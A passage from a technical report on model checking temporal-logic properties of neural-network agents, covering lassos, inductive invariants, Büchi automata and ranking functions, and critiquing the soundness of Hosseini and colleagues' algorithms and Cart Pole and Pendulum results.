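Every method so far stops at a fixed step, but "the carts never collide" and "the pendulum eventually stands upright" put no limit on the number of steps. No algorithm can settle every claim of this kind, so a practical method has to look for cases where a finite argument is enough. Hosseini and colleagues look for short runs that already decide the formula, runs that return to an earlier state, and sets of states that no run can leave.

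### What a finite run settles

A finite run can refute "always φ" but not "eventually φ" (◇φ). Finite runs can still prove ◇φ if every path reaches φ within k steps, and an exact solver can check this condition as a bounded formula.

Finite runs can both prove and refute "until". The aircraft in the first section has to stay at or below 250 knots until it reaches 10,000 feet. We can prove this by showing that on every path it reaches that height within k steps without speeding first. A single run in which it exceeds 250 knots before getting there refutes the property, but a run that only fails to reach 10,000 feet within k steps does not, because the aircraft might still get there later.

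"Release" works in a similar way. The robot arm has to move slowly up to and including the first step at which its door is closed. A proof shows that the door closes within k steps on every path and that the arm is slow until then. One run in which the arm moves fast too early refutes the property. The bounded formula that Hosseini and colleagues print for "release" swaps the two parts. It requires the door to be closed at every step up to some step i, and the arm to be slow only at step i. A run in which the door is closed from the start and the arm moves fast at step 0 and slowly at step 1 breaks the rule but satisfies the printed formula.

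They call this method bounded-path model checking. The table shows what it and the two methods explained in the rest of this section can do for each operator. An entry means the method can settle some formulas of that form, but not all.

| Method | Always □φ | Eventually ◇φ | Until ψ U φ | Release ψ R φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | refutes | proves | proves and refutes | proves and refutes |
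| Lassos | neither | refutes | refutes | refutes |
| Inductive invariants | proves | refutes | refutes | proves |

We can prove "eventually" only by checking bounded paths, and this requires a deadline of k steps that every path meets. Such a deadline may not exist. Suppose a drone starts at an unknown, unbounded height and descends one meter per step. Every flight lands, but for any k, some flight takes longer than k steps. If the starting height is at most 100 meters, k = 100 is enough.

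### Runs that return to an earlier state

To refute "eventually φ", we need an infinite path on which φ never holds. A finite search can find one that returns to an earlier joint state. From there the agents repeat their actions because their policies are fixed, and the environment can repeat its choices, so the path can repeat the same loop forever. Such a path is called a lasso, and it consists of a stem from an initial state followed by the loop.

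For example, suppose the first cart starts at 0.2 and moves left by 0.1 while the wind pushes it right by 0.1, so it is back at 0.2 after one step. If the second cart sits on its target in still air, the whole state has repeated. Constant wind can therefore hold the first cart at 0.2 forever, which refutes ◇(|e₁| ≤ 0.05). A cart that starts at 0.4 can reach the same loop after a stem of one windless step.

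For a recurrent cart, the hidden state has to repeat too, so a repeated position doesn't by itself make a loop.

Trained controllers sometimes get caught in loops. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes bad runs in two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Some of these runs are periodic orbits, which last forever. But a run that approaches such an orbit without reaching it never repeats a state exactly, so a search for exact repetition will miss it.

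### Violations without a loop

*A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) recalls Vardi and Wolper's result that if a finite-state system violates an LTL formula, some lasso violates it. A search for lassos is therefore enough for finite-state systems. The result doesn't carry over directly to systems with infinitely many states, such as those with neural agents.

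Take a number x that starts at 1 and halves at every step. It never reaches 0, so "eventually x ≤ 0" is false. But each value is smaller than all earlier ones, so no state repeats, and a lasso search returns Unknown at every depth. (In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic x does become 0, after 1,075 halvings, so here the model violates a property that the running program satisfies.)

An inductive invariant can refute "eventually x ≤ 0". The set x > 0 contains the initial state, and halving never leaves it, so x is always positive. This works only if every path avoids the goal. Suppose that at each step the environment may either halve x or set it to 0. The path that halves forever still violates the property, but neither method can find the violation, because that path contains no loop and other paths reach 0, so no invariant can exclude it. A weaker condition would be enough, requiring each state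 in the set to have at least one successor in the set, whereas an inductive invariant requires all successors to be in it.

Tools that analyze whether programs terminate already search for endless runs that never repeat a state. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius, 2026) combines two of them in a tool called MoAT, for programs with whole-number variables and no neural networks. One of the two, LoAT, looks for a cycle in the program that can run forever, even if the values keep changing, as in a loop that adds 1 to x while x is positive. The other, KoAT, proves that a cycle must end. It can do so with a ranking function, a quantity that is bounded below and keeps decreasing, like the drone's height in the earlier example, and this doesn't require a single deadline that holds for every run.

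Rosarius tested MoAT on 318 C programs with a 60-second limit per check. One property was that a chosen variable eventually leaves the range from −64 to 63. MoAT proved it for 16 programs and refuted it for 295, leaving seven undecided. It is an open question whether these techniques would work with dozens of ReLU units per step.

### A loop made of two paths

The lasso search that Hosseini and colleagues print as their Algorithm 3 works with sets of states, not with individual runs:

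1. P⁽⁰⁾ is the set of initial joint states at which φ is false.
2. P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of successors of states in P⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ at which φ is false.
3. If P⁽ᵗ⁾ shares a state with any earlier set, the algorithm returns False. If this hasn't happened by the maximum depth, it returns Unknown.

According to a check made for this report, the rule in step 3 is unsound. The check covered the printed algorithm, not the code behind the experiments. One example is a system with three states, a, b and goal. It can start in a or b. It moves from a to b and from b to goal, where it stays.

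| Path | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in a | a | b | goal |
| Starting in b | b | goal | goal |

Both paths reach the goal, so "eventually goal" is true. But P⁽⁰⁾ contains a and b, and P⁽¹⁾ contains b, so the algorithm finds a shared state and returns False at depth 1. Neither path visits b twice, since b is the second state of one path and the first state of the other.

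The paper's proof assumes that if a state belongs to both sets, a single run visits it at both times. But membership in the two sets only means that some run visits the state at each time, and the two runs may be different.

Continuous systems easily run into this problem. Suppose the drone starts between 1 and 3 meters up and descends one meter per step. After one step, the flights still in the air are at heights up to 2 meters. This overlaps with the starting range, so the algorithm returns False, although every flight lands within three steps. Such false loops happen to be less likely for an agent with memory than for a memoryless one, because the hidden numbers must coincide too.

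Hosseini and colleagues warn against running the search with bound propagation, since a loop might pass through states that no run reaches. The same false verdict can arise even when the sets are exact.

We can fix this by requiring both visits to be on one path. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) defines a lasso this way, as a single sequence of states whose last state equals an earlier one. The recursive MILP encoding already has variables for every step of a single run, so we add the constraints that φ is false at each step and that the joint state at step t equals the joint state at some earlier step t′. At depth 20 there are 210 pairs of steps, and binary variables can select among them. In the example with a, b and goal, these constraints have no solution.

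Rounding can still make the solver accept a false loop. With Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a drone that descends by 10⁻⁷ meters per step may appear to stand still, and the solver could accept its first two states as a loop. But from a height of one meter, the drone lands after ten million steps. Checking the loop again in exact arithmetic would expose the error.

The paper's argument for refuting "release" also mixes paths, because it requires a loop on which the door never closes and, separately, a run in which the arm moves fast. Suppose that on one path the door stays open and the arm is slow forever, and on another the door is closed from the start and the arm is slow for one step and then fast. Both paths obey the rule, but the two searches together report a violation. A single finite run can always refute a false "release", so this entry in the table needs no loop.

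### Sets that no step can leave

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state, that no step leads out of, and in which φ holds everywhere. These three facts prove that φ holds at every step of every path, however long. A lasso can't prove this because it is only one path.

The earlier proof that the carts stay at least 1 apart used the set of states in which both are within 0.4 of their targets. Any limit r from 0.4 to 0.5 works in place of 0.4. No step leaves the set if 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, which means r ≥ 0.2. The set contains the initial states if r ≥ 0.4. Within the set, the gap between the carts is at least 2 − 2r, which is at least 1 if r ≤ 0.5.

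To test a proposed invariant, a solver looks for a state inside the invariant with a successor outside it. This takes one copy of the system's constraints, however long the system runs, so a proof about the infinite future can be easier than one about 50 steps. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gives an example in which neural networks steer through a two-dimensional maze. NNV, a tool that over-approximates the reachable states step by step, finished within seconds but couldn't prove some of the controllers safe for 50 steps, because its approximation errors had built up. An inductive invariant proved those controllers safe.

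An invariant can also let us check the network separately from the physics. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a proof that a family of controllers is safe, derives a condition on their actions, and checks that the network meets this condition in every state of an invariant. In the cart example, if a cart starts within 0.4 of its target, any move that brings it within 0.3 before the wind acts is safe. We then only have to check the network's outputs for inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, without simulating any steps.

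### Invariants for networks with memory

The first work on invariants for recurrent networks did not model an environment. To avoid unrolling, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, keep one copy of the network, turn each stored value into an ordinary input, and add an input for the time t. An invariant then bounds the stored values as a function of t.

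In a small example, a network adds its input, which lies between −3 and 3, to a stored number and applies ReLU. The stored number starts at 0 and can grow by at most 3 per step, so at step t it is at most 3(t − 1). The output is therefore at most 3t, so it stays below 16 for the first five steps. The method gets the bound 3(t − 1) from a template, a fixed form with adjustable constants. If the solver can't confirm that a candidate bound is an invariant, or the bound is too loose to prove the property, the method adjusts it and tries again.

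Jacoby and colleagues' method verified speaker recognition networks orders of magnitude faster than unrolling, but it proved properties only up to a chosen time limit. The limit matters in their example because the output can reach 18 at the sixth step.

The 2023 algorithm by Hosseini and Lomuscio removed the time limit and added the environment. It tries only one candidate invariant, the set of all states that satisfy the property. It computes every action the recurrent agent might take when observing these states, then checks whether any of these actions can lead to a state that violates the property.

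This candidate fails for many true properties. Suppose a cart with momentum must never pass position 1. If the cart is at 0.99 and rolling right at full speed, it satisfies the property now but violates it a moment later. Real runs may never reach that state, but the test includes it. The algorithm then returns False, which here means only that the proof failed. A better candidate would also limit the speed near position 1.

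### Growing and shrinking a candidate

Hosseini and colleagues' Algorithm 4 searches for better candidates in two ways. The first starts with the initial states and adds all states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the collected states form the smallest possible invariant, since every state in it is reachable. For the carts, this happens at the first step.

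The set can also keep growing forever. If the carts start exactly on their targets, the reachable distances are at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. This maximum approaches 0.2 without reaching it, so every step adds new states and the search returns Unknown at any depth. The property is therefore harder to prove for this restricted set of starting states, even though it is easier to satisfy. Proving it for a larger set, such as all starting states within 0.4 of the targets, solves the problem because the proof also covers the smaller set.

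Alternatively, the algorithm begins with the whole state space and shrinks it. After one step from anywhere, the system must be in some smaller set, and after two steps in a smaller one still. If the carts' distances can never exceed 4, the limits are

4, 2.1, 1.15, 0.675, 0.4375.

From the fourth step on, every run is within 0.4375 of its targets, wherever it started, which is close enough to prove the required gap. The first few steps from the real initial states need a separate check. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant. This approach suits policies that pull the system back from any state, but it is useless if the state space is unbounded.

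The growing search can stop when a step reaches no new states, but this can be hard to check. To find a new state at step t, the solver has to look for one that some run of t steps reaches and no shorter run reaches. The condition on shorter runs puts a "for all" inside a "there is", which a single MILP can't express. An algorithm for linear real arithmetic could decide the question, probably slowly. With boxes from bound propagation, the test is easy because it only compares their limits, but the boxes may be too loose.

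Algorithm 4 as printed also never checks the initial states against the property. Suppose we require □(|e₁| ≤ 0.35). The property is false, because the first cart may start at 0.4. The algorithm begins its checks after one step, when the distance is at most 0.3. It finds no violation and, because the step added no new states, returns True. Checking the initial states first would fix this.

### The Cart Pole results

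Hosseini and colleagues used Algorithm 4 to check three trained Cart Pole policies. The property was

□(θ ≤ ε and |x| ≤ 1),

where θ is the pole's angle and x is the cart's position. The cart starts in the middle of the track with the pole vertical. They tried four values of ε, with a maximum search depth of 9 and a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Recurrent units | ε = π/40 (4.5°) | ε = π/30 (6°) | ε = π/20 (9°) | ε = π/10 (18°) |
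|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | False, 2.7 s, depth 2 | False, 2.3 s, depth 1 | False, 2.0 s, depth 1 | False, 2.3 s, depth 1 |
| 32 | True, 41.3 s, depth 3 | timeout, depth 9 | 7,571 s, depth 8, no invariant reported | timeout, depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | True, 9.8 s, depth 1 | True, 5.3 s, depth 1 | True, 9.3 s, depth 1 | True, 11.7 s, depth 2 |

The policy with two hidden layers of 16 units has as many hidden units as the one with a single layer of 32, but it was far easier to verify, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The paper concludes that the two-layer policy is "guaranteed to keep the pole balanced indefinitely", but the formula limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls to the other side still satisfies it.

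The table also has a logical problem. A larger ε makes the property weaker. Any proof for π/40 is also a proof for π/10, and any run that breaks the limit of π/10 breaks the limit of π/40 at the same step or earlier. None of the three rows fits this pattern:

- The 16-unit policy breaks the loosest limit after one step but the strictest only after two.
- The 32-unit policy has a proof for the strictest limit, but the checks for two looser limits timed out. The proof came from the growing search, whose stopping test doesn't involve ε at all. Once it had found no new states at depth 3, the same 41-second calculation should have settled the whole row.
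- The two-layer policy needed depth 1 for the three stricter limits and depth 2 for the loosest.

The 32-unit result for π/20 is odd in another way. An answer of True would require an invariant, False would contradict the proof for π/40, and the algorithm should return Unknown only at depth 9 or after 10,000 seconds.

The proofs at depth 1 are also hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. They come from the shrinking search, which at depth 1 tests whether the whole state space satisfies the property. The state space does not satisfy it, because the cart's position ranges from −4.8 to 4.8.

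Hosseini and colleagues don't discuss any of this. Their code may differ from the printed algorithm, and the verdicts may well be correct, but the published table is weak evidence for them. The invariants would be much better evidence, because anyone could test the three conditions with a different solver. The paper describes the search for these invariants but doesn't print them.

### The Pendulum results

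In the Pendulum experiment, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The property was an "eventually" formula, ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end and 1 is the top. The four values of ε correspond to coming within about 32, 26, 18 and 8 degrees of vertical. The property holds if the pendulum gets that close once, even if it doesn't stay there.

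Hosseini and colleagues used bounded paths to look for a proof and Algorithm 3 to look for a loop, up to depth 20. In the standard version of the task a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so 20 steps cover one second of movement. The table gives the running time and, in brackets, the depth.

| Recurrent units | y ≥ 0.85 | y ≥ 0.90 | y ≥ 0.95 | y ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 s (15) | 32 s (13) | 86 s (19) | 183 s (20) |
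| 20 | 2,156 s (19) | 6,903 s (20) | 5,314 s (20) | 6,012 s (20) |
| Two layers of 10 | 8,626 s (18) | timeout (20) | timeout (20) | timeout (20) |

For the lowest target, doubling the number of units in one layer made the check 36 times slower, and arranging 20 units in two layers made it 144 times slower. On Cart Pole, however, the two-layer policy was easier to check.

The depths for the 10-unit policy are inconsistent, whatever the verdicts were. The search for 0.90 ended at depth 13. If it ended because every path had reached 0.90 by then, every path had also reached 0.85, so the search for 0.85 should not have continued to depth 15. If it ended because it found a loop that stays below 0.90, that loop also stays below 0.95, so the search for 0.95 should not have continued to depth 19.

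The paper ranks the 10-unit policy as the worst of the three. How much to trust that ranking depends on how the code searches for loops. Algorithm 3, as printed, can mistake two paths for one when the system starts in a range of positions, as the pendulum does. An engineer could easily confirm a real loop by starting the simulation at the reported state and checking whether it returns to that state.

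### IC3 as a possible next step

Hosseini and colleagues write that their work opens the way for other advanced verification methods. One candidate is IC3, a model-checking method for unbounded safety properties. IC3 builds an invariant from many small checks, each covering a single step. It keeps a series of sets that over-approximate the states reachable within one step, two steps and so on. When one of these sets contains a state from which the system can violate the property, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous set leads there. If none does, it removes the dangerous state, along with as many similar states as it can justify removing. If one does, IC3 repeats the check for that state and continues backward until it can remove a state or reaches an initial state, which gives a counterexample. When two neighboring sets become equal, they form an invariant.

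IC3 is attractive for recurrent agents because each check needs at most one copy of the networks. At depth 9, the Cart Pole policies with 32 hidden values have up to 288 recurrent units that can be on or off, while a one-step check has 32. But hidden states are real-valued, so IC3 could never finish removing dangerous states one at a time. It would have to expand each one into a whole region that it can safely remove, in a space with dozens of dimensions.

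IC3 would help mainly with "always" properties. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* says it closes the gap for unbounded safety but falls short on liveness. Rosarius's tests on C programs show a similar split. The model checker nuXmv, running its IC3 engines, refuted the "eventually" property for 297 programs, two more than MoAT, but proved it for only seven, while MoAT proved it for 16.

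## Nested formulas: what full LTL requires

The methods of the previous section handle one unbounded operator applied to a condition on the current state. Full LTL also allows one operator inside another. "Eventually always p" (◇□p) requires p to hold forever from some step on, as when a cart settles near its target for good. "Always eventually p" (□◇p) requires p to hold at infinitely many steps, as when a patrol robot keeps returning to its charger. If p means that the robot is at its charger, a robot that is there only on every second step satisfies □◇p but not ◇□p.

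A finite run can refute "always p" and fulfil "eventually p", but it cannot settle □◇p or ◇□p, because p may hold forever afterward or never again. A lasso refutes □◇p if p is false throughout the loop, even if p held before the loop began. It refutes ◇□p if p is false in at least one step of the loop.

### A state can have more than one future

Hosseini and colleagues treat a nested formula one operator at a time. Their Algorithm 3, the lasso search for ◇φ, collects the states at which φ is false, where φ may be any LTL formula. This makes sense if φ is an inequality, which is either true or false at each state. But if φ is □p, its truth depends on what happens next, and a state in a non-deterministic system can have many futures. By the paper's definition, a state satisfies □p only if p holds forever on every path from it.

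Suppose a drone is on a roof. At each step it may stay there or take off. If it takes off, it spends one step in the air, then lands at its base and stays there.

| State | Landed? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | yes | roof, air |
| Air | no | base |
| Base | yes | base |

Every path satisfies ◇□(landed). If the drone never takes off, it stays landed throughout, and if it does take off, it stays landed once it reaches its base. But on the path where it stays on the roof forever, it never reaches a state from which it is certain to remain landed, because it could always take off at the next step.

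Checking the inner formula state by state therefore tests a branching-time property, written AF AG(landed) in CTL, which holds if every path reaches a state from which every path stays landed. The drone does not satisfy this property. Algorithm 3 puts the roof in its initial set, finds the roof again one step later and returns False, although the LTL formula is true. The repair from the previous section, which requires both visits to lie on one path, does not help, because the drone can spend two steps in a row on the roof.

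The mistake can invalidate refutations but not proofs. If every path reaches a state from which all futures stay landed, then every path eventually stays landed. More generally, if "not" applies only to single inequalities, requiring an inner formula to hold on all paths from a state, rather than only on the path in question, makes a specification stricter, so a system that meets the stricter version also meets the original. For □◇p the two versions are equivalent. If every path from the start keeps returning to p, then so does every path from any reachable state, since it is the tail of a path from the start.

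### How far the "full LTL" claim reaches

Hosseini and colleagues describe their work as a framework for full LTL. Their definition of satisfaction does cover every LTL formula, and bounded formulas are decidable however deeply they nest. For unbounded formulas, they give three theorems, one for each method. They assume that we can settle whether the system satisfies φ and ψ, and conclude that we can then solve certain formulas built from φ and ψ.

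That assumption is too weak, because evaluating the outer operator requires determining at which joint states φ holds, not just whether it holds from the initial states. For example, the first cart violates □(|e₁| ≤ 0.25) because it may start at 0.4, and so does a cart stuck at 0.4 with a jammed wheel. But ◇□(|e₁| ≤ 0.25) is true of the working cart and false of the jammed one, so the outer verdict can't be derived from the inner one. Algorithm 3 as printed tests φ only on the environment's state, although two agents in the same physical state can have different futures if their memories differ.

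The experiments don't fill this gap. Their only nested formulas, in the multi-agent task, are ◇≤ᵗ□≤ᵗp and □≤ᵗ◇≤ᵗp, with t from 0 to 9. Both are bounded, so checking them requires neither loops nor invariants. For t = 9, ◇≤⁹□≤⁹p requires p to hold for ten consecutive steps, beginning no later than step 9, so whether it holds depends only on the path up to step 18. This formula neither implies ◇□p nor follows from it. An agent can satisfy it and then leave its landmark for good at step 19, while an agent that first arrives at step 10 and stays forever satisfies ◇□p but not the bounded formula.

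"Full LTL" therefore accurately describes the specifications the framework can express, but not the unbounded ones it can reliably decide. For nested unbounded formulas, its operator-by-operator approach can yield correct proofs, but refuting "eventually" formulas requires a different method.

### Reading a path with an automaton

The standard method for finite systems avoids the problem because it never evaluates an inner formula separately. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, start from this method, which has four steps:

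1. Negate the formula. A violation of φ is then a single path that satisfies "not φ".
2. Translate the negated formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads an infinite path step by step and changes its own state as it goes. Some of its states are marked, and it accepts a path if it can read it while visiting marked states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton.
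3. Form the product, in which the system and the automaton run side by side. Each state of the product is a pair, made up of a system state and an automaton state.
4. Search for an accepting cycle, which is a reachable cycle that passes through a marked state. Repeating it forever gives a violation. If there is none, the system satisfies φ.

For the drone, the negation of ◇□(landed) is □◇(in the air). Its automaton needs only two states, which we can picture as a flag. The flag goes up after each step in the air and down after any other step, and "up" is the marked state. The product has four reachable pairs:

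| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| (roof, down) | (roof, down), (air, down) |
| (air, down) | (base, up) |
| (base, up) | (base, down) |
| (base, down) | (base, down) |

The only marked pair is (base, up), and no path returns to it, so there is no accepting cycle and the formula is true. The state-by-state check gave the wrong answer for this formula.

An automaton can also track several goals. For the office robot that must keep returning to two offices, Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state automaton. It waits for a visit to one office, then for a visit to the other, then passes through its marked state and starts again.

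Some formulas need a nondeterministic automaton. The negation of □◇p is ◇□(not p), meaning that from some point on, p is always false. An automaton reads a path one step at a time, and the steps read so far cannot show whether p has occurred for the last time. The automaton therefore starts in an unmarked state and may move to a marked state at any step, which amounts to guessing that p will not occur again. It can remain in the marked state only while p stays false, and if p occurs, that run ends. The automaton accepts the path if at least one run stays in the marked state forever.

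### What breaks when states are real numbers

The first three steps also work for neural agents. The automaton only reads which inequalities hold, so the product adds one variable with a few possible values to the joint state. The search for a cycle fails because there are infinitely many pairs to explore, and a violation need not contain a cycle.

The stricter requirement ◇□(|e₁| ≤ 0.2) is false for the first cart, because a cart that starts at 0.4 in a constant gust of 0.1 gets ever closer to 0.2 without reaching it. Yet there is no accepting cycle. Whenever |e₁| is greater than 0.2, the next distance is at most 0.5|e₁| + 0.1, which is smaller than |e₁|, so the cart never visits the same position outside the limit twice. A verifier that applied the finite-state rule, "no accepting cycle, so the formula holds", would therefore certify a false statement.

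One remedy is to group the states into finitely many cells and search those, but this can introduce cycles that no real run follows. Suppose we want to prove ◇□(|e₁| ≤ 0.25), and one cell contains every position more than 0.25 and at most 0.4 to the right of the target. From there, the cart's next position is between 0.025 and 0.3. Part of that range lies in the same cell, so the cart appears able to stay in it forever, although it leaves within two steps. Dividing the cell at 0.3 removes the false cycle. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of coordinates. The larger Cart Pole policy gives a joint state of 36 numbers, and halving each range once produces about 69 billion cells.

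Abate (*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, 2025) considers this growth the main obstacle to finite abstractions and recommends certificates as an alternative. A certificate is a function on the system's states whose properties amount to a proof. Inductive invariants and ranking functions are examples.

### Counting down the visits to marked states

To prove an LTL formula, we have to show that every path of the product visits marked states only finitely often. A ranking function V does this if it assigns each reachable state a number that is at least 0 and meets two conditions:

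- No step increases V.
- Every step out of a marked state decreases V by at least some fixed amount η > 0.

A path that starts with V = v can then leave marked states at most v/η times. The fixed amount is necessary when V can take any real value, because otherwise V could fall by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on forever.

For the drone, the automaton marks only steps in the air, so we can leave the automaton out and treat "air" as the marked state. Let V be 1 on the roof and in the air, and 0 at the base. Staying on the roof and taking off both leave V at 1, and landing at the base lowers it to 0. The drone is therefore in the air at most once. This proves ◇□(landed) on every path, even though a drone on the roof can still take off however long it has waited.

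Now take the first cart and the requirement ◇□(|e| ≤ 0.25), writing e for its distance. The marked states are those with |e| > 0.25, and a suitable ranking function is

V(e) = ReLU(|e| − 0.225).

The next distance e′ satisfies |e′| ≤ 0.5|e| + 0.1, which leaves three cases:

1. If |e| ≤ 0.25, then |e′| ≤ 0.225. V is 0 after the step, so it has not increased.
2. If |e| > 0.25 and |e′| ≤ 0.225, then V falls from more than 0.025 to 0.
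3. If |e| > 0.25 and |e′| > 0.225, then V falls by |e| − |e′|. This is at least 0.5|e| − 0.1, which is more than 0.025.

Both conditions hold with η = 0.025. V is at most 0.175 at the start, so the cart is outside the limit for at most 0.175/0.025 = 7 steps. After the last of these steps it stays within 0.25 forever, whatever the wind does, which proves the formula. The bound is loose, since the true maximum is two.

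This result also follows from an invariant, because every path is within 0.25 after two steps and no step leaves that set. But the same ranking function V would still prove the formula if the cart could start arbitrarily far away, where no single number of steps would be enough for every path.

V is a small neural network, because ReLU(|e| − 0.225) = ReLU(e − 0.225) + ReLU(−e − 0.225). A solver can therefore check V with the MILP encoding used for policies. The solver searches for a single step that breaks one of the two conditions. The encoding needs one copy of the closed loop and two copies of V, one for the state before the step and one for the state after.

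### Learning a ranking function

V was easy to guess for one cart. For larger systems, Giacobbe and colleagues train a neural network to be the ranking function. They apply this to digital hardware, and one of their examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. The specification requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The automaton for the negation waits, then guesses either that the buffer will never again be full or that it will never again be empty.

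After the guess "never full again", the ranking function V equals the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. It falls by one at each step, from 8 when the buffer is empty to 1 when it is full. For the buffer alone, V would then jump to 14, breaking the rule that it never increases. In the product this cannot happen, because a full buffer disproves the guess and the automaton has no move left.

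The training data are random runs of the product. For a step from a state with value V to one with value V′, the loss is ReLU(V′ − V + ε) if the step leaves a marked state, and ReLU(V′ − V) otherwise, where ε is a small positive margin. A total loss of zero means that the network meets both conditions on every sampled step. To check all possible steps, the method rounds the weights to whole numbers and uses a solver to search for a step that breaks a condition. The method adds any such step to the training data and resumes training. If the solver proves that no such step exists, the network is a valid ranking function and the specification holds.

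Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. Their networks had two hidden layers, of eight and five units. The method solved 180 tasks, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools, and 117 for nuXmv and 57 for ABC, both academic model checkers. The solver found counterexamples that required retraining on only four tasks. Training generally took less than five minutes, and on nearly all tasks the solver's check took longer than the training.

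The method failed on all ten tasks from one design, a video controller, because training never reached zero loss. Such a failure doesn't show whether the property holds, because the method can prove formulas but not refute them. The tests covered only finite systems, where registers hold a limited number of bits and a whole-number ranking function cannot fall forever.

### Certificates for infinite systems

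For programs with unbounded integers, Rosarius checks whether any run can visit marked states infinitely often, instead of searching for a cycle. MoAT, the tool from the previous section, settled □◇(x ≥ 0) for 305 of the 318 C programs and another nested formula, "whenever x is below −5, it later becomes positive", for 302.

In *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) work with real-valued states and search for ranking functions among polynomials of a fixed degree. If no single polynomial works, they look for several that together prove the specification, which often allows a lower degree. In one experiment, three coupled oscillators must visit a region only finitely often. In another, a predator-prey model with four variables must visit two regions at least once each and eventually stay in a third forever.

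They also tried closure certificates, which *Closure Certificates* (2023) introduced. A closure certificate is a function of two states, so it has twice as many variables, and it must be non-negative whenever the system can get from the first state to the second. In both experiments, the search found no single closure certificate of degree four or less, but it found two or three functions that together serve as a certificate. With several functions, a proof can use different countdowns in different regions.

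| Work | System | Nested property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Hardware designs, finite | Various | Up to 5 hours per task |
| Rosarius | C programs, whole numbers | □◇(x ≥ 0) and others | 1.11 s on average, over all formulas tested |
| Oumer and colleagues | Oscillators, 3 real variables | A region visited only finitely often | 50 s (two closure functions together: 391 s) |
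| Oumer and colleagues | Predator-prey, 4 real variables | ◇a ∧ ◇b ∧ ◇□c | 210 s (three closure functions together: 3,003 s) |

In the last row, a, b and c stand for being in each of the three regions.

The results on real-valued systems are the closest to neural agents, but they don't transfer directly. The search requires the next state to be a polynomial function of the current one. This excludes ReLU networks and non-deterministic effects such as wind, although the underlying theorems allow several possible next states. For the oscillators, Oumer and colleagues replaced sin x with x − x³/6, so the proof covers the approximated system.

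Abate describes the wider programme, in which a learner proposes a certificate and a solver either confirms it or returns a counterexample. The article reports no experiments and lists what is still missing, above all methods that scale and maintained software. For many kinds of certificate, it is also unclear whether one exists whenever the property holds. If not, even an unlimited search could fail to find a certificate for a property that holds.

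Partial observation adds a difficulty when no model of the environment is available. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists building certificates from the inputs and outputs of a partially observed system as a problem for future research. The verifier of an MN-MAS has an easier task because it has the full model and can define V on the joint state.

### What a method for neural agents would need

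A sound treatment of full LTL for neural agents could combine two searches. To refute a formula, the solver would look for a lasso in the product. The single-run constraints from the previous section would need to include the automaton's state and require a marked state in the loop. To prove the formula, a learner would propose a ranking function and the solver would check it.

Some formulas would still get the answer Unknown, including ◇□(|e₁| ≤ 0.2), which is false but has no violating lasso. *Fast Ramsey Quantifier Elimination in LIRA (with applications to liveness checking)* (Lichtner, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for such cases. It handles questions about infinite sequences in which every earlier state has a given relation to every later one, as long as linear arithmetic can express the relation. It can for the cart, which from a distance e between 0.2 and 0.4 to the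 right of its target can later reach exactly the positions above −0.2 and up to 0.5e + 0.1. The sequence 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, … fits this relation and stays above 0.2, so it refutes the formula without a loop. But for a trained network, it is hard to work out which states can follow which.

Checking a proof with a solver looks manageable. For the Cart Pole policy with two layers of 16 units, adding two copies of a ranking network as small as the ones for hardware would increase a one-step check from 32 units to 58, far fewer than the 320 in a ten-step bounded check. The difficulty is finding a function of 36 numbers that never increases on any reachable step, and none of these works attempts that for an agent with memory.

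## What several agents add

In an MN-MAS, the joint policy consists of the individual policies, so adding agents requires no new kind of constraint and the earlier encodings still apply. But the constraints become harder to solve, a ranking function needs more inputs because the joint state contains every agent's memory, and examining one agent at a time may no longer be enough. With several agents, one can also ask whether a property holds for any number of agents and whether a group could reach a goal if it chose its policies well.

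### How the problem grows

Simple Spread, the multi-agent task that Hosseini and colleagues tested, has as many landmarks as agents. The agents should cover all the landmarks without colliding. Each agent has 16 recurrent units and can move in one of four directions or do nothing.

| Quantity | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the agents' positions | 4 | 8 |
| Hidden numbers | 32 | 64 |
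| Numbers each agent observes | 8 | 16 |
| Combinations of actions at one step | 25 | 625 |
| Recurrent ReLU evaluations over 18 steps | 576 | 1,152 |

The number of ReLU units grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the number of on-or-off combinations grows exponentially. One agent's 16 units have at most 65,536 combinations per step, two agents' units have at most about 4.3 billion, and four agents' units have at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Bound propagation rules out some of these combinations, but every agent observes every position, so loose bounds on one agent's position also loosen the bounds on the other agents' units.

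### When agents can be checked separately

The two carts don't affect each other, so the earlier proof of the required gap splits into two proofs, one for each cart, that the cart stays within 0.4 of its target.

Now suppose a spring connects the carts and adds 0.2 times each cart's distance to the other's next distance:

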